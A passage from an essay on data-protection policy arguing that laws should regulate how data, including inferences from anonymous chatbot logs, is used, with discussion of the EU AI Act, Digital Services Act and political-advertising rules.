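In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues for regulating how data is used rather than giving extra protection to listed kinds of sensitive data, such as health or religion. Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so these lists either miss a great deal or grow to include nearly everything. They are also a poor guide to danger. Few include home addresses, but a stalker can do more harm with a victim's address than with their religion. Solove concludes that the law should base protections on the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or sharing data.

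The same reasoning applies to the line between personal and anonymous data. A health service could use the finding about late-night distress to staff its crisis lines, and a lender could use it to time advertisements. A rule about the data has to allow both uses or restrict both, whereas a rule about use can allow the first and forbid the second. A rule about use also protects people who have never used the chatbot, and it doesn't become weaker when someone invents a better way to re-identify records.

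Rules about use can also be simpler for the people they protect. The lender has to follow them whether or not Marta complains, so she doesn't have to discover which group she is in, find the company responsible and work out which of its data describe her. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would partly work this way, because the company would have to justify a risky inference in advance.

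### Vulnerability, sensitive data and politics

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026 that kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

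This ban does cover a segment inferred from anonymous data, because it applies whether or not the data are personal. The Commission's guidance on the ban includes an example much like the lender's, in which an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. An adaptive chatbot that looked for such people during conversations could break the same rule without storing anything about them.

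The ban is narrower than it sounds, though. The guidance says that loneliness and grievances are not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience them. A recent separation may not count for the same reason. A lasting mental illness could count as a disability, and serious debt as an economic situation, but the regulator would still have to show that the AI system exploited the vulnerability and that significant harm was likely. An ordinary loan at a fair price would probably fall outside the ban, even if the lender used signs of distress to find its customers.

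The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people and choose which advertisements to show them. Sensitive data include health, religion and political opinions, but not debt. Platforms also may not profile anyone for advertising if they are reasonably certain that the person is a minor. Neither rule requires proof of harm.

These rules apply to a segment inferred from anonymous data only when the platform uses personal data to place someone in it. If a social network learned from an anonymous table how distressed people behave and then searched its users' accounts for the same signs, that would be profiling. The distress label would probably count as health data, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact can themselves be sensitive. But an advertisement matched only to the subject on the screen would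 not involve profiling. The rules may not cover advertisements inside a chatbot, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, is stricter about personal data. A campaign may use such data to target online political advertisements only if the data came from the person they describe and that person explicitly agreed to this particular use. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data, even with consent. It also forbids targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.

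Suppose a political party learned from anonymous chats that tenants worried about mould were often undecided. It could talk about mould in a speech or advertise beside articles about damp flats, because neither requires personal data about the audience. It could not buy a broker's list of tenants and show them the advertisement online, because the tenants did not provide the data themselves for that purpose. The regulation therefore does not restrict what the party learns about the group, but it blocks one of the main ways to act on it.

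Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them. Rules about how data is used can therefore change what large companies do, but the withdrawal also took an inexpensive channel away from small parties that had no interest in profiling anyone.

### Secret targeting and second uses

Targeting is hard to detect for the people it reaches, and sometimes for the company, so laws on how data is used would achieve little if regulators had to wait for complaints.

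Regulators can check for themselves whether advertisements target distressed people. The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms and search engines publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, with the main criteria used to choose each audience. An archive would not reveal that an advertising system had learned on its own to target distressed people, but a tester could create fake users who differ only in whether they sound distressed and compare the advertisements they see. The Capitol Forum's reporter used a simple version of this method on DeepAI. Outsiders could not easily imitate months of conversation, so regulators would also need access to the company's records.

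Harm to an individual is also hard to prove. In the earlier invented experiment, about half of the 150 distressed people who saw the advertisement and took out loans would have borrowed anyway. Nobody can tell which half, so each borrower would struggle to win a lawsuit. But a regulator could show that the advertisement led to about 75 extra loans and then examine what those loans typically cost people. Legislators can also forbid a practice that is usually harmful, as they did with advertising based on sensitive profiles.

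The strongest objection to regulating the targeting rather than the data is that data kept for one purpose can later be used for another, as happened with the 1940 census answers and with the chat logs that OpenAI had to give the publishers. A rule about use protects people only while it remains in force and the holder of the data obeys it.

A supporter of regulating use can reply that storing intimate conversations is itself risky, so the law could require companies to delete them sooner. That would fit Solove's approach, which counts collection among the activities that can do harm. It would also be a rule about data, much like the GDPR's duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary, so the two approaches overlap. Scrubbed logs need limits on access and storage because someone may trace them to individuals. The law also needs to limit what people do with published findings about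 groups, since they can use those findings to target a group without identifying anyone.

Neither approach gives dissidents much protection from their own government. The GDPR and the AI Act both exclude national security, and an authoritarian state can write any exceptions it wants into its own laws. Deleting conversations early helps more, because an intelligence service cannot obtain a record that no longer exists. The service can still use any pattern that the provider published before the deletion.
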